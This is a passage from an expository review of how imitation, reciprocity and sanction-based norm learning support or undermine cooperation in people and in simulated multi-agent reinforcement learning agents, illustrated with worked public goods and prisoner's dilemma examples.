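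In pairwise games, cooperation therefore does best when agents ignore their own payoffs and imitate successful neighbours. But in public goods games where an agent's neighbours are seldom neighbours of each other, cooperation spreads more easily if agents give their own payoffs more weight and look at fewer neighbours.

### People on networks

All of this assumes that people copy successful neighbours. In 2007, Kirchkamp and Nagel reported an experiment in which some participants saw what each neighbour earned, while others saw only the average earnings of the cooperators and the defectors around them. The two groups behaved alike, and both cooperated less than theory predicted. In 2010, Grujić and colleagues found no evidence in another network experiment that people imitated successful neighbours. Researchers have since described behaviour in such experiments as moody conditional cooperation,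 in which people respond to how many neighbours cooperated and to what they did last time themselves, but not to what anyone earned.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, note that all of Kirchkamp and Nagel's participants had some information about payoffs, so any of them could have used it to imitate. In their own experiment, they arranged 144 participants in sets of 16 on a small grid without edges, where everyone had four neighbours. In each of 50 rounds, participants picked one colour, which stood for cooperating or defecting, to play against all four. Two cooperators earned 5 points each and two defectors 1 each. A defector earned 6 from a cooperator, who earned nothing. Eighty participants saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and the other 64 saw only the choices.

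Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within roughly ten rounds in both conditions, and its overall level did not differ significantly between them. However, people who could see that their neighbours had earned much more than they had were more likely to change their behaviour than people in the same position who couldn't see it. Imitation would explain this, but the researchers acknowledge that seeing a large gap in earnings may simply have provoked an emotional reaction.

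The effect was also small compared with that of habit. Having cooperated in the previous round raised the probability of cooperating by 35 percentage points, while each additional cooperating neighbour raised it by about 3 and seeing earnings lowered it by about 4.

The grid alone was not enough to keep cooperation high. In this game, a cooperator gives up 1 point and the neighbour gains 5, so the ratio of 5 exceeds the number of neighbours, 4. From earlier work, Grujić and Lenaerts had expected 45% to 60% cooperation, but they observed 30% to 40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. The grid may have been too small, since the formula above gives a threshold of 7 for *N* = 16 and *d* = 4. But Grujić and Lenaerts also cite an experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues in which cooperation was low on much larger networks, even though the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours.

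### Copying the practices of richer groups

In cultural group selection, a successful group's practices can spread when the group conquers its neighbours, attracts migrants, or is copied by outsiders. Copying doesn't require any group to die out, and Boyd and Richerson showed mathematically in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002) that it can spread practices quickly.

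The Cultural Evolution Society's *Coordination and norms*, a teaching unit based on this research, includes a simulation with two competing norms. Two people who follow the better norm earn 3 each, and two who follow the other earn 1 each. When followers of different norms meet, the one following the better norm earns 0.5 and the other earns 2. If a share *p* of a group follows the better norm, its followers earn 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, and everyone else earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The better norm therefore spreads within a group only if more than a third of members already follow it.

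Suppose 60% of one group and 10% of another follow the norm at the start. If the groups never observe each other, everyone in the first group adopts the norm and everyone in the second abandons it. The same happens if 1% of observations are of the other group. At 2%, the norm spreads through the second group as well.

Part of the reason is that everyone who meets a follower of the better norm gains 1 unit, whichever norm they follow themselves. This gives followers no advantage over their groupmates, but it makes the whole group richer. A member of the second group who earns 1 and sees someone in the first group earn 3 copies that person with a probability of 88%. Without the shared benefit, the first group's members would earn 2, and the probability would be 73%.

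Like stag hunting, this norm is worth following once enough others follow it, but contributing to a public good is not worthwhile for the individual even then. If one of four free riders copied contributing from a richer group, it would earn 8 units while its groupmates earned 28 each, and it would soon copy them and stop contributing. Some other force, such as sanctions or conformity, must first make contributing stable within a group. Competition between groups can then favour the cooperative norm over other stable ones. It can also combine good norms that arose in different groups, as Boyd and Richerson showed.

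Evidence that this has happened in human history is mostly indirect. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied 759 people from nine clans in four pastoral ethnic groups in Kenya. People were more willing to cooperate with members of another group if its culture resembled their own, which the researchers interpret as a sign that competition between groups shaped their norms. But people may find it easier to trust or understand others who share their norms, regardless of how those norms spread. The finding also doesn't show that any group copied a richer one.

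Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, agrees that cultural groups compete but doubts that their competition depends on conformity or a readiness to punish norm-breakers, as existing models propose. People seem to evaluate norms and shape them to serve their own interests. If so, a norm may have spread because it suited the people who designed it. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* mentions another difficulty, a cancellation effect between groups. If cooperative groups mostly compete with each other, their advantage over uncooperative groups matters less, and costly cooperation becomes harder, though not impossible, to evolve.

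### When people move instead of practices

Copying spreads practices from rich groups to poor ones, but people often move from poor groups to rich ones and bring their habits with them. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (Mesoudi, 2018) models a group of cooperators that draws migrants from a much larger population of defectors. Each cooperator gives up 0.2 to produce a benefit of 1, which the group shares. Cooperators also punish defectors, which reduces a defector's payoff by up to 0.5 and a cooperator's by up to 0.1. With these values, cooperators earn more than defectors if over half of the group cooperates.

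If nobody changed their behaviour after moving, migration eliminated cooperation, but slowly, because the group attracted fewer migrants as it became poorer. Conformity could prevent this. With a maximum migration rate of 10% per step, cooperation survived when agents sampled five members of the group and had a conformity strength of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Weak conformity was worse than none. At a strength of 0.1, cooperation disappeared in about 100 steps instead of several thousand, because agents began to copy defection once most of the group defected.

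Success-based copying could preserve cooperation too, even though it spreads free riding in an ordinary public goods game. While cooperators were in the majority, newcomers saw that defectors earned less after punishment, and switched to cooperating. With heavier punishment, this worked at higher rates of migration.

Mesoudi calls this an extreme case, because all the migrants start as defectors and none bring useful skills. In the studies he reviews, migrants often move about halfway towards their adopted society's values in each generation, although some attitudes hardly change. Researchers don't know whether conformity, payoffs or something else produces these shifts.

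### Choosing a group before choosing a person

A person may belong to several groups at once, such as a family, a workplace and a choir. *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents with several groups. Each agent decides whom to copy by choosing one of its groups, then a member of that group. Under the individual-based rule, it chooses the group at random and favours members who earn more. Under the group-based rule, it favours groups with a higher average payoff and then chooses a member at random. A combined rule favours higher payoffs in both steps.

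The running example shows how these rules differ. Suppose an agent belongs to one group with three contributors and another with only one. The groups average 29 and 23 units per member. If "favouring" means choosing with a probability proportional to earnings in that group, the agent's chances of copying a contributor are as follows:

| Rule | How it chooses a group | How it chooses a member | Chance of copying a contributor |
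|---|---|---|---|
| Group-based | by average payoff | at random | 53% |
| Random copying | at random | at random | 50% |
| Combined | by average payoff | by payoff | 38% |
| Individual-based | at random | by payoff | 35% |

Only the group-based rule does better than chance, and only slightly. The combined rule does badly because the groups differ by 6 units on average, while a contributor and a free rider in the same group differ by 20.

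Wang and colleagues calculated how productive the common pool has to be for cooperation to become the more common behaviour. If each agent belongs to two groups of four in a very large population, the multiplier must, by their formulas, exceed 1.6 under the group-based rule, about 3.1 under the combined rule and 4 under the individual-based rule. The running example has a multiplier of exactly 1.6, so it is on the boundary even under the group-based rule. At a multiplier of 4, a contributor gets back everything it puts in, so there is no longer a dilemma. These thresholds are approximations that assume payoffs influence copying only weakly.

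The researchers also let agents copy each other's rules along with their behaviour. Cooperators then tended to hold the group-based rule, and group-based copying in turn favoured cooperation. The same pattern appeared when they ran the model on 24 real networks of 31 to 510 people, including co-authors, politicians and email contacts. The model used only the connections between these people, who never played the game themselves. The differences could be small. In a network of co-authors in history, cooperators with the group-based rule made up 15.1% of the population, and those with the individual-based rule made up 12.8%.

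If everyone belongs to one large group, group-based copying becomes random because there is no other group to compare it with, and the other two rules favour defection. Cooperation could recover when a shared member or group connected several separate groups. Groups of about five to nine members did best in the examples Wang and colleagues examined. They suggest publicising successful groups to promote cooperation, for instance through the design of online platforms.

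### Why a group is rich

A group's average payoff includes the losses that free riders impose on their groupmates, which a free rider's own payoff leaves out. But the average also depends on things unrelated to cooperation, so it would help to know why a group succeeds before publicising its success. Suppose four free riders start each round with 40 units instead of 20 because they own better land. They keep 40 each, while the members of a fully contributing group with ordinary land earn 32 each. An agent that copies the richer group will stop contributing, even though the landowners would have earned more if they had all contributed.

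Even if a group owes its wealth to its practices, an observer may not know which ones. The Cultural Evolution Society gives the example of the cargo cults that arose on Pacific islands after the Second World War. Islanders built wooden control towers and performed military drills, hoping to become as wealthy as the American soldiers they had watched. An observer can reduce such mistakes by comparing groups with similar resources, or by checking whether a group became richer after it adopted a practice.

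Neither check shows whether the wealth came from other people. If four free riders with ordinary land take 20 units from each member of a neighbouring group of four, they also end up with 40 each. Their income rises when they begin raiding, and the raid counts as socially desirable under the working definition, which excludes outsiders. The raid adds nothing to the total wealth of the eight people, yet an agent that copies the raiders because they are rich will also try to rob another group.

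## Copying in repeated interactions

The agents discussed so far copy others to learn what to do. An agent that meets the same partner many times can also copy the partner to influence it. Under tit-for-tat, the best-known rule of this kind, an agent cooperates in the first round and then does whatever its partner did in the previous round. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat program won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which pairs of programs played a prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma with two players and two choices.

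### How tit-for-tat makes cooperation pay

The running example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if only two players share the pool. Each receives 20 units, and a contribution of 20 grows to 32, of which each player gets 16. The table shows what a player earns in one round:

| | Partner contributes | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 32 | 16 |
| Keep | 36 | 20 |

In a single round, a player earns 4 units more by keeping its money, whatever the partner does. But if the partner plays tit-for-tat, it will copy a contribution in the next round, which brings the player 16 units. A selfish player should therefore contribute if the probability of another round is above one quarter.

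A player who always keeps its money against tit-for-tat earns 36 in the first round but only 20 in each later one, when it could have earned 32 if it had always contributed. But if the partner never contributes, contributing only loses money. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that both tit-for-tat and permanent defection can therefore be stable.

A tit-for-tat player doesn't need to know what anyone earns, so the 20-unit gap that misleads success-based copiers can't mislead it. It also never falls more than 20 units behind its partner, however long the game lasts. A partner can exploit it once, but it then responds in kind, and the partner can't exploit it again without first contributing in a round when the tit-for-tat player keeps its money.

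All this depends on copying one's own partner. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (Ueda, 2025) examines players who instead copy someone in the same role in another group, as an employee might copy a colleague who handles a different product. The copier is guaranteed to do as well as the colleague only if the payoff of each action doesn't depend on what other players do. In the two-player game, the payoff does depend on the partner's action, so if the copier and the colleague both contribute but only the colleague's partner also contributes, the colleague earns 32 and the copier 16. The copier's own partner also has no reason to contribute, because its actions don't affect what the copier does next.

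A player with no history with a partner could copy how others have treated that partner. *Imitative Trust versus Indirect Reciprocity* (Saavedra, Smith and Reed-Tsochas, 2013) simulated agents that decided whether to help someone by looking either at how that person had treated others or at how others had treated that person. Agents that used only the first kind of information ended up cooperating, while those that used only the second ended up defecting. With only the second kind, a free rider whom others have helped looks just as deserving as a contributor. When people's own records were often unavailable, copying how others had treated them was still better than choosing at random.

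### One mistake

Suppose Anna and Ben both play tit-for-tat, and Anna keeps her money by mistake in round 2:

| Round | Anna | Ben | Anna earns | Ben earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | contributes | contributes | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | keeps (mistake) | contributes | 36 | 16 |
| 3 | contributes | keeps | 16 | 36 |
| 4 | keeps | contributes | 36 | 16 |
| 5 | contributes | keeps | 16 | 36 |

They now take turns retaliating and earn 26 each on average instead of 32. Only another mistake can end this, and it is as likely to lead both players to keep their money as to contribute it. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kim, Choi and Baek, 2021) calculates that two tit-for-tat players who make rare mistakes spend a quarter of all rounds in each of the four possible combinations. In this game, that also gives an average of 26. Making mistakes rarer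 doesn't help in the long run, because the mistakes that would repair the damage become rarer too.

A rule called win-stay, lose-shift makes it easier to recover from mistakes. A player repeats their last choice if it earned 32 or 36 and switches if it earned 16 or 20. After Anna's mistake, she would keep her money again and Ben would switch to keeping his. Both would then earn 20, switch, and be contributing again by round 4. The rule's weakness is that a player using it contributes every other round to a partner who never contributes. The player is also responding to their own payoffs rather than copying anyone.

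Even a reliable tit-for-tat player influences its partner only if the partner finds out that contributing raises its own payoff. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which two players began with random rules for responding to the previous round. They tried small changes to their rules and kept any that raised their own payoffs. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2. Only about 6% of pairs ended up cooperating, and most of the rest ended up defecting.

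The researchers then replaced one selfish learner with a learner that tried to raise the pair's total payoff when the two earned about the same, and to reduce the gap between their payoffs when they didn't. Most pairs now cooperated. At first the new learner occasionally cooperated even though this lowered its own payoff. It then came to cooperate conditionally, which gave its selfish partner a reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat creates the same incentive, but here one of the players had to learn to cooperate conditionally.

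### When cooperation takes many steps

In the public goods game, each round contains one clearly labelled choice. Cooperation usually takes longer than that and is harder to recognise. In a computer game called Coins, two players move around a grid of 25 squares where coins in each player's colour appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If one player steps left towards a coin of its own colour, a partner who copies the step may be heading for a coin of the first player's colour, so whether a movement is considerate or harmful depends on where it is made.

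Earlier researchers had dealt with this by training an agent to play both cooperatively and selfishly. The agent predicted the consequences of each of its partner's actions, classified the action as cooperation or defection, and switched between its two ways of playing. This worked almost perfectly in Coins. The method is harder to use when the agent can't predict the consequences, or when there are many degrees of cooperation. It may also be unclear what full cooperation would be. For example, gathering food isn't defection if the group needs some members to do that while others clean a river.

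Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, took a different approach at DeepMind. Their agents, which they called imitators, matched how cooperative another agent was without necessarily copying its movements. The other agent, the innovator, was an ordinary reinforcement learner that cared only about its own reward. An imitator received its usual reward from the game plus a term proportional to

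−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²,

where *N* measures how cooperative an agent's recent actions have been. If the innovator scores 3 and the imitator 1, the penalty is 4 before scaling. The imitator can avoid it by cooperating more. It would pay the same penalty with a score of 5, so it has no incentive from this term to be more generous than the innovator.

In one version, the researchers chose the measure themselves. In Coins, for example, an agent lost a point of *N* whenever it took a coin of the other player's colour. Older actions counted for less, so an innovator that improved its behaviour would eventually be forgiven.

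In the other version, a neural network called the niceness network learned what counted as cooperative by estimating how an innovator's action changed the imitator's expected future reward. If an action lowered that expected reward from 10 points to 8, its niceness was −2. The imitator then used the same network to judge its own actions, assuming that what harmed it would harm the innovator too. This works only if the agents have the same possible actions and the same interests. After training in Coins, the network gave an average score of −0.35 for taking the other player's coin and almost exactly 0 for taking one's own.

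One test was Harvest, a game in which five agents collect apples that grow back faster when other apples remain nearby. If the agents strip a patch completely, it never recovers. In this game, the researchers scored an agent higher for taking apples that had several others around them.

Five selfish agents did well early in training, but as they became better at collecting apples, they exhausted the supply sooner and their total fell. On average, they collected an apple a tenth of the way through the game. If they had spread their collecting evenly, the average would have been halfway through. Groups with one innovator and four imitators also began to overharvest, but they recovered, harvesting more sustainably and collecting more in total than the selfish groups. Imitators with the ready-made measure recovered faster and further than those with the niceness network, which had to learn what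 cooperation was while the apples were disappearing.

In the four-player version of the running example, imitation gives a selfish innovator a strong incentive to contribute. A player loses 12 units by contributing, but gets 24 back if the other three copy it in the next round. Without a leader, tit-for-tat works less well in groups, because a player who withholds its contribution to punish one free rider denies 8 units to every other member, including those who contributed.

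Eccles and colleagues also tested whether ordinary copying was enough. They used Cleanup, a game in which apples stop growing unless agents leave them to clean a polluted river. They removed the reward for matching niceness but still trained imitators to act like the innovator. The group did no better than selfish agents. An imitator that learns the innovator's habits over many games doesn't respond when the innovator stops cleaning in the current one, so the innovator has no reason to keep cleaning.

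With the full method, the innovator led regular trips to the river and the imitators joined in. But when the researchers put several copies of a trained innovator together without imitators and let them continue learning, cleaning soon declined. The innovator had learned that cooperating benefited it when imitators were present, and that benefit disappeared without them.

Later researchers have tried to make such responses more precise. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) built agents that keep track of favours and harms. If a partner has raised such an agent's expected reward by 3 and the agent has raised the partner's by 1, the agent owes the partner 2. The agent then earns a bonus for helping the partner, or for harming it if the balance is negative. These agents led selfish learners to cooperate in Coins and the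 repeated prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the niceness network, this method assumes that each agent can see the other's rewards.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, avoid that assumption by having an agent imagine itself in its partner's position. Suppose it expects its partner to contribute in the two-player game. If it contributes too, it would earn 32 in either position. If it keeps its money, it would earn 36 in its own position and 16 in its partner's. Adding the earnings from both positions favours contributing, by 64 to 52. The agent can retaliate by instead subtracting the earnings in its partner's position from its own, which favours keeping, by 20 to 0.

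The agent learns both ways of playing and switches between them depending on how it expects its partner to respond. In tests, a single agent of this kind could get standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The researchers restricted the method to two players because with more it becomes unclear whom to punish.

### Copying an action or copying a strategy

A strategy is a rule that determines a player's action in every situation that may arise. Tit-for-tat players copy their partners' actions, but someone who wants to become a tit-for-tat player has to copy a strategy, which nobody can see directly.

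Suppose a bystander, Cara, watches two tit-for-tat players for five rounds. Both contribute every time and earn 32 per round. Cara concludes that she should contribute, and does so in every round of her own game. If her partner plays tit-for-tat, she will also earn 32 per round and never notice that she missed anything. But if her partner always keeps its money, this happens:

| Round | Cara, who always contributes | Her partner | A tit-for-tat player in her place | Its partner |
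|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 36 | 16 | 36 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 16 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 180 | 96 | 116 |

Cara earns 16 units less than a tit-for-tat player would, but the larger effect is on her partner's incentive. Over five rounds, a free rider earns 116 against tit-for-tat, less than the 160 it would earn by contributing, but it earns 180 against Cara. If enough bystanders learn what she learned, free riding becomes profitable. In a population of tit-for-tat players and unconditional contributors, a rare free rider earns more than the others once more than about 69% of the population contributes unconditionally.

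Watching longer would not have helped Cara if nobody made a mistake. *Imitation with incomplete information in 2x2 games* (Antony, Wu and Szeto, 2011) considers all 32 strategies that consist of a first move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Eight of them start by cooperating and continue after mutual cooperation, so any two players using these strategies cooperate in every round, and an observer cannot tell which of the eight each player uses. To recognise a tit-for-tat player, Cara would have to see how it responds to a partner who keeps its money.

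An observer who correctly identifies tit-for-tat may still not copy it. Kim and colleagues calculate that when players make occasional mistakes, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate unconditionally, because this stops the cycle of retaliation. In the two-player game, an unconditional cooperator earns almost 32 per round against a tit-for-tat partner, while two tit-for-tat players earn 26 each, so an observer who copies whoever earns most will prefer the unconditional cooperator. The best reply to unconditional cooperation is to defect unconditionally, so a population that always moves to the best reply goes from tit-for-tat to defection in two steps.

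Ruebeck (1999), in *Imitation dynamics in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, modelled a population in which unsuccessful players try to copy successful ones but have to infer their strategies from remembered games. The imitators sometimes mistake a winning strategy for a worse one that would have produced the same moves. The worse strategy then spreads, or declines more slowly than it should, and in the long run cooperation disappears. Cooperation did not disappear when successful strategies spread without such confusion.

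Cooperation survived in Antony and colleagues' model, but in a less forgiving form. Their imitators copied only the parts of a strategy they had seen in use and kept their own habits for other situations. For example, Alice always defects and her partner Bob plays tit-for-tat. She sees him cooperate in the first round, defect after she exploits him, and defect again after both defect. If she copies all this, she will cooperate once and then always defect. When she next plays Bob, she also sees him keep cooperating after both cooperate. She can copy that too, but she still hasn't seen him forgive a partner who starts cooperating again.

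By then she has become a grim trigger player, who cooperates until somebody defects and then always defects. This was the most common strategy at the end of the simulations. It was also the most common when players could copy complete strategies, but partial copying made tit-for-tat even rarer. When players paid less attention to differences in payoff, grim trigger took over almost completely. Forgiving strategies are at a disadvantage here because defectors rarely see the forgiveness.

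Uncertainty about strategies can also help cooperation. Kim and colleagues studied an observer that sees only defection and knows that three strategies could produce it. One is unconditional defection, but the other two can lead to cooperation in situations the observer hasn't seen. If the observer considers all three equally likely, its best choice is win-stay, lose-shift, as long as the cost of cooperating is less than about 48% of the benefit to the partner. This can make a defecting population cooperative.

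After seeing only cooperation, an equally uncertain observer will choose win-stay, lose-shift only if the cost is below about 22% of the benefit. In the running example, the cost is 25% of the benefit (4 units out of 16), so the observer would defect against cooperators.

The models probably disagree because their observers use different methods to fill the gaps in what they have seen. Ruebeck's players can mistake one strategy for another, Antony and colleagues' players fall back on their old habits, and Kim and colleagues' observers calculate the best reply to everything that might be true. This last method is hardly imitation, and it requires the observer to know both the payoffs and the possible strategies.

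### Imitating first and then committing

An agent joining an established population may not need to learn the members' whole strategies. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, imagine an AI system that assists surgeons. Experienced surgeons may prefer to work fast and inexperienced ones to work cautiously. The system isn't told which kind it has been paired with, but it has records of surgeons working with one another.

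To imitate a surgeon completely, the system would have to learn what surgeons do after every possible history of their work with a partner. If two people each choose among three approaches, each operation has nine possible combinations. A history of five operations can then take 59,049 forms, and a history of twenty can take about 12 billion billion, which is more than any hospital's records could cover.

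The researchers therefore propose a strategy called imitate-then-commit. The agent imitates members of the population for a limited number of rounds and counts how often each combination of actions occurs. It then picks one of its partner's actions at random, favouring those that occurred more often. For the rest of the game, it keeps to the mixture of actions it used in the rounds when the partner chose that action. If both players were always cautious, for example, the agent remains cautious.

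This requires two assumptions about the population. The first, compatibility, is that two members who play each other do about as well as in an efficient equilibrium, and reach that level within the rounds that the agent imitates. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by deviating alone, and it is efficient if no other equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off. The second, consistency, is that each member does about as well against any partner as it would have done by using the best single action throughout.

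Compatibility means that the partner does well while the agent is imitating. Once the agent commits, the partner could keep repeating the action the agent picked and earn on average what it earned from that action before. A consistent partner will find a reply that is about as good or better. The agent therefore needs enough records only for the opening rounds rather than the whole game. The saving shrinks if members take a long time to learn to work together, because the number of records needed still grows exponentially with the length of the opening.

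If members are compatible but not consistent, they may respond to one unfamiliar move by refusing to cooperate for the rest of the game, as grim trigger players do. The agent would then have to imitate them perfectly.

If members are consistent but not compatible, even unlimited records of their behaviour may be useless. The researchers construct a game in which each player's choice between A and B affects only its partner's payoff. Some partners gain more from A and others from B. Members have no selfish reason to prefer either, and may all have settled on B. If they have, an agent that studies them will see only B and can't learn which partners would prefer A. Whichever it chooses, it may give its partner 2 points instead of 4 in every round.

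In the prisoner's dilemma, even a population that meets both assumptions can have bad habits. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to defect, so mutual defection counts as efficient under this definition. Consistency also ignores how a player's moves affect the partner's later moves, which is what makes tit-for-tat work. It compares a player's earnings with what another action would have earned if the partner had made the same moves, and on that comparison a contributor always loses 4 units per round. If everyone in a population keeps their money, an agent that imitates them and then commits will keep its money too, and it and its partner will each earn 20 units per round when they could have earned 32.

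## Learning what is approved

Eight of the ten colleagues who share the kitchen described earlier would prefer it clean, but a newcomer who copies their behaviour will leave dirty plates in the sink. Doing what they approve of would mean washing up. An injunctive norm (what people approve of) therefore looks like a better guide than a descriptive norm (what people do), provided the newcomer can learn what it is. The newcomer can listen to what the others demand, watch whom they punish, notice what sacrifices they make, or see whom they admire. Researchers have built simulated agents that learn in each of these ways.

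### Telling a norm from a habit

Everyone in an office may drink coffee at ten and knock before entering a room, but colleagues will object only if a newcomer doesn't knock. An agent that copies the majority treats both habits alike. Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013), in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, ask what changes when agents can tell them apart.

Their agent needs two kinds of evidence before it accepts a norm. When it hears a demand ("You must answer when asked") or an evaluation ("It is impolite not to answer"), it stores the rule as a candidate. It then watches whether others comply. If the share who comply passes a threshold, it accepts the candidate as a norm. If it sees no compliance for a set time, it drops the candidate. Behaviour alone never produces a candidate, so the agent won't conclude that people are obliged to litter, however many of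 them do.

The threshold makes the agent depend partly on what is common. Suppose a note on the fridge tells everyone to wash up, but only two of the ten colleagues do, and the threshold is half. The newcomer will ignore the note, although eight of the ten agree with it.

The researchers tested a simplified version in a grid world where agents paint the square they stand on red, black or grey. Painting a square red scores 2 points of interference for each black square in view and 0.75 for each grey one. Painting it black scores 2 for each red square and 0.75 for each grey one, and painting it grey scores 0.75 for each red or black one. With four red squares, three black and one grey in view, red scores 6.75, black 8.75 and grey 5.25, so grey is the least disruptive. With seven red squares and one black, red is the least disruptive, scoring 2 to grey's 6.

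Agents that couldn't recognise norms divided their choices between minimising interference and copying their neighbours' colour. Their worlds always ended up a single colour, which could be any of the three. With norm-recognising agents added, there were more grey squares, and more worlds kept two colours, one of which was always grey.

Cecconi and colleagues conclude that imitation can make behaviour regular without making it socially desirable. The public goods game supports this conclusion better than the simulation does. The simulation had no agents that only imitated to serve as a comparison. The norm-recognising agents could also send one another messages about which colour to use, which may explain part of the difference. Once a world is uniform, grey is no better by the model's own measure, because painting another red square in a red world interferes with nothing. Cecconi and colleagues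 acknowledge that the preference for grey has to come from outside the model, for instance if grey stands for a more sustainable way of living.

### Learning from punishment

People often don't say what they expect of others. Drivers, for example, rarely explain the customs of the road to one another, but they honk. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes reinforcement learners built at DeepMind that learn from such signs of disapproval. The agents don't know one another's rewards, which companies may want to keep secret and human drivers couldn't publish. But they learn of every punishment in the group, as if through gossip or a shared database.

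Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that takes a picture of a situation in which one agent could punish another and estimates how likely the punishment is. It trains on what actually happened, and an agent that could have punished but didn't counts as having approved. The agent then receives a bonus for punishing when its classifier puts the probability at 50% or more, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing when the probability is lower. It gets no bonus for obeying the rule itself, but learns to obey to avoid being punished. When another agent's beam first hits it, it freezes for 25 steps. If it is hit again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for a while.

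The classifier can turn a weak tendency into a rule. Each training batch contained up to 32 punishments and 1,024 non-punishments, but the researchers gave the two classes equal total weight. The classifier therefore recommends punishing any behaviour that the group punishes more often than average. Suppose agents take 3% of all opportunities to punish, but 10% when the other agent has just planted blue berries. The classifier will give blue planters a score of 78%, so agents will earn a bonus for punishing them, even though the group left them unpunished 90% of the time. Vinitsky and colleagues observed their agents magnifying weak patterns in early, largely random punishment, and called this a bandwagon effect.

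In one of the two test games, sixteen agents live among patches of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more patches it occupies, so the group does best when it agrees on one. Replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each would like to leave it to the others. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Agents take on the colour of the berries they last planted and may turn grey after eating, so others can see who has been planting and which colour. In the other game, apples grow well only if agents settle on one of two kinds of pollution and concentrate on cleaning it up.

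The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. In both, agents with classifiers coordinated better than ordinary reinforcement learners and earned more in total, even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how the agents used punishment. In the berry game, they became more likely to hit free riders and agents that planted a colour other than the dominant one.

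Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue at the start and punish free riders, their classifiers learn to approve of planting blue. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each patch yields berries in proportion to its colour's share of the field, and agents eat whatever they find. If a berry of a colour the eater doesn't favour is worth 1, the field is worth the following:

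| Field | Berries produced | Average value of a berry | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All red or all green | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A third of each colour | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.44 |

The blue norm is socially desirable compared with a mixed field, but it lowers the total by a third compared with red and makes nobody better off, because those who prefer green get 1 per berry either way. An agent gets the same bonus for punishing in line with the group whichever colour the group has chosen.

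The method also depends on how much agents see and how long they keep learning. In the cleaning game, agents that learned only from punishments they witnessed themselves did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as those with access to all punishments. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifiers from learning after an early phase, because otherwise earnings rose quickly and then fell. They could not establish why earnings fell. Agents may have kept hitting cooperators at random, which would have trained the classifiers to recommend hitting them. Or, once a bad behaviour had disappeared, the classifiers may have stopped classifying it as something the group punished.

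*NormGym* (2026) tests whether newcomers can learn a norm that already exists. It places a newcomer, controlled by an AI model or a human participant, among simulated characters in settings such as a café. When someone is sanctioned, a red X marks them for one step. Some norms apply to only one of three groups, which wear different coloured shirts. Suppose people in blue shirts have to order before they sit down. A newcomer in a green shirt who sees an X on a seated character in blue has to work out whether the problem was the seat, the missing order or something else, and whether the same rule applies to green shirts. The newcomer can finish its task, such as taking a seat and later leaving, without following the norm, so finishing doesn't show that it has understood the norm.

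In such a test, the newcomer learns from sanctions against others. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a sanction by this effect, as any information caused by other people that makes someone less likely to take one action than another when they would otherwise have been more likely to take it. Nobody has to lose any points. A remark in the café such as "Can you believe he sat down before ordering?" is a sanction if it changes what a listener does, even if the offender has already left.

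### Why a pointless rule can help

Some norms, such as those about what colour to wear to a funeral, have no direct effect on anybody's welfare. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* that such a rule can help agents learn to enforce a useful one.

Eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. By then it had little chance of working out which kind had caused the drop. As with cassava, following a rule could protect agents that didn't know what made them ill.

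Some groups had no rule about berries. In others, eating the poisonous kind marked an agent by changing how its colour appeared to the rest. In a third set of groups, eating one particular harmless berry left the same mark. Any agent that hit another with a beam lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. If the target was marked, the attacker also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Punishing therefore gained points on average only if the chance of hitting a marked agent was better than 4 in 7.

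Agents without a rule never learned to avoid the poison. With a rule, they first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only afterwards began to avoid the forbidden berry. Groups that also had the silly rule avoided the poison better, and they eventually ate fewer forbidden berries in total even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. Some groups with only the useful rule went back to hitting unmarked agents, but no group with both rules did.

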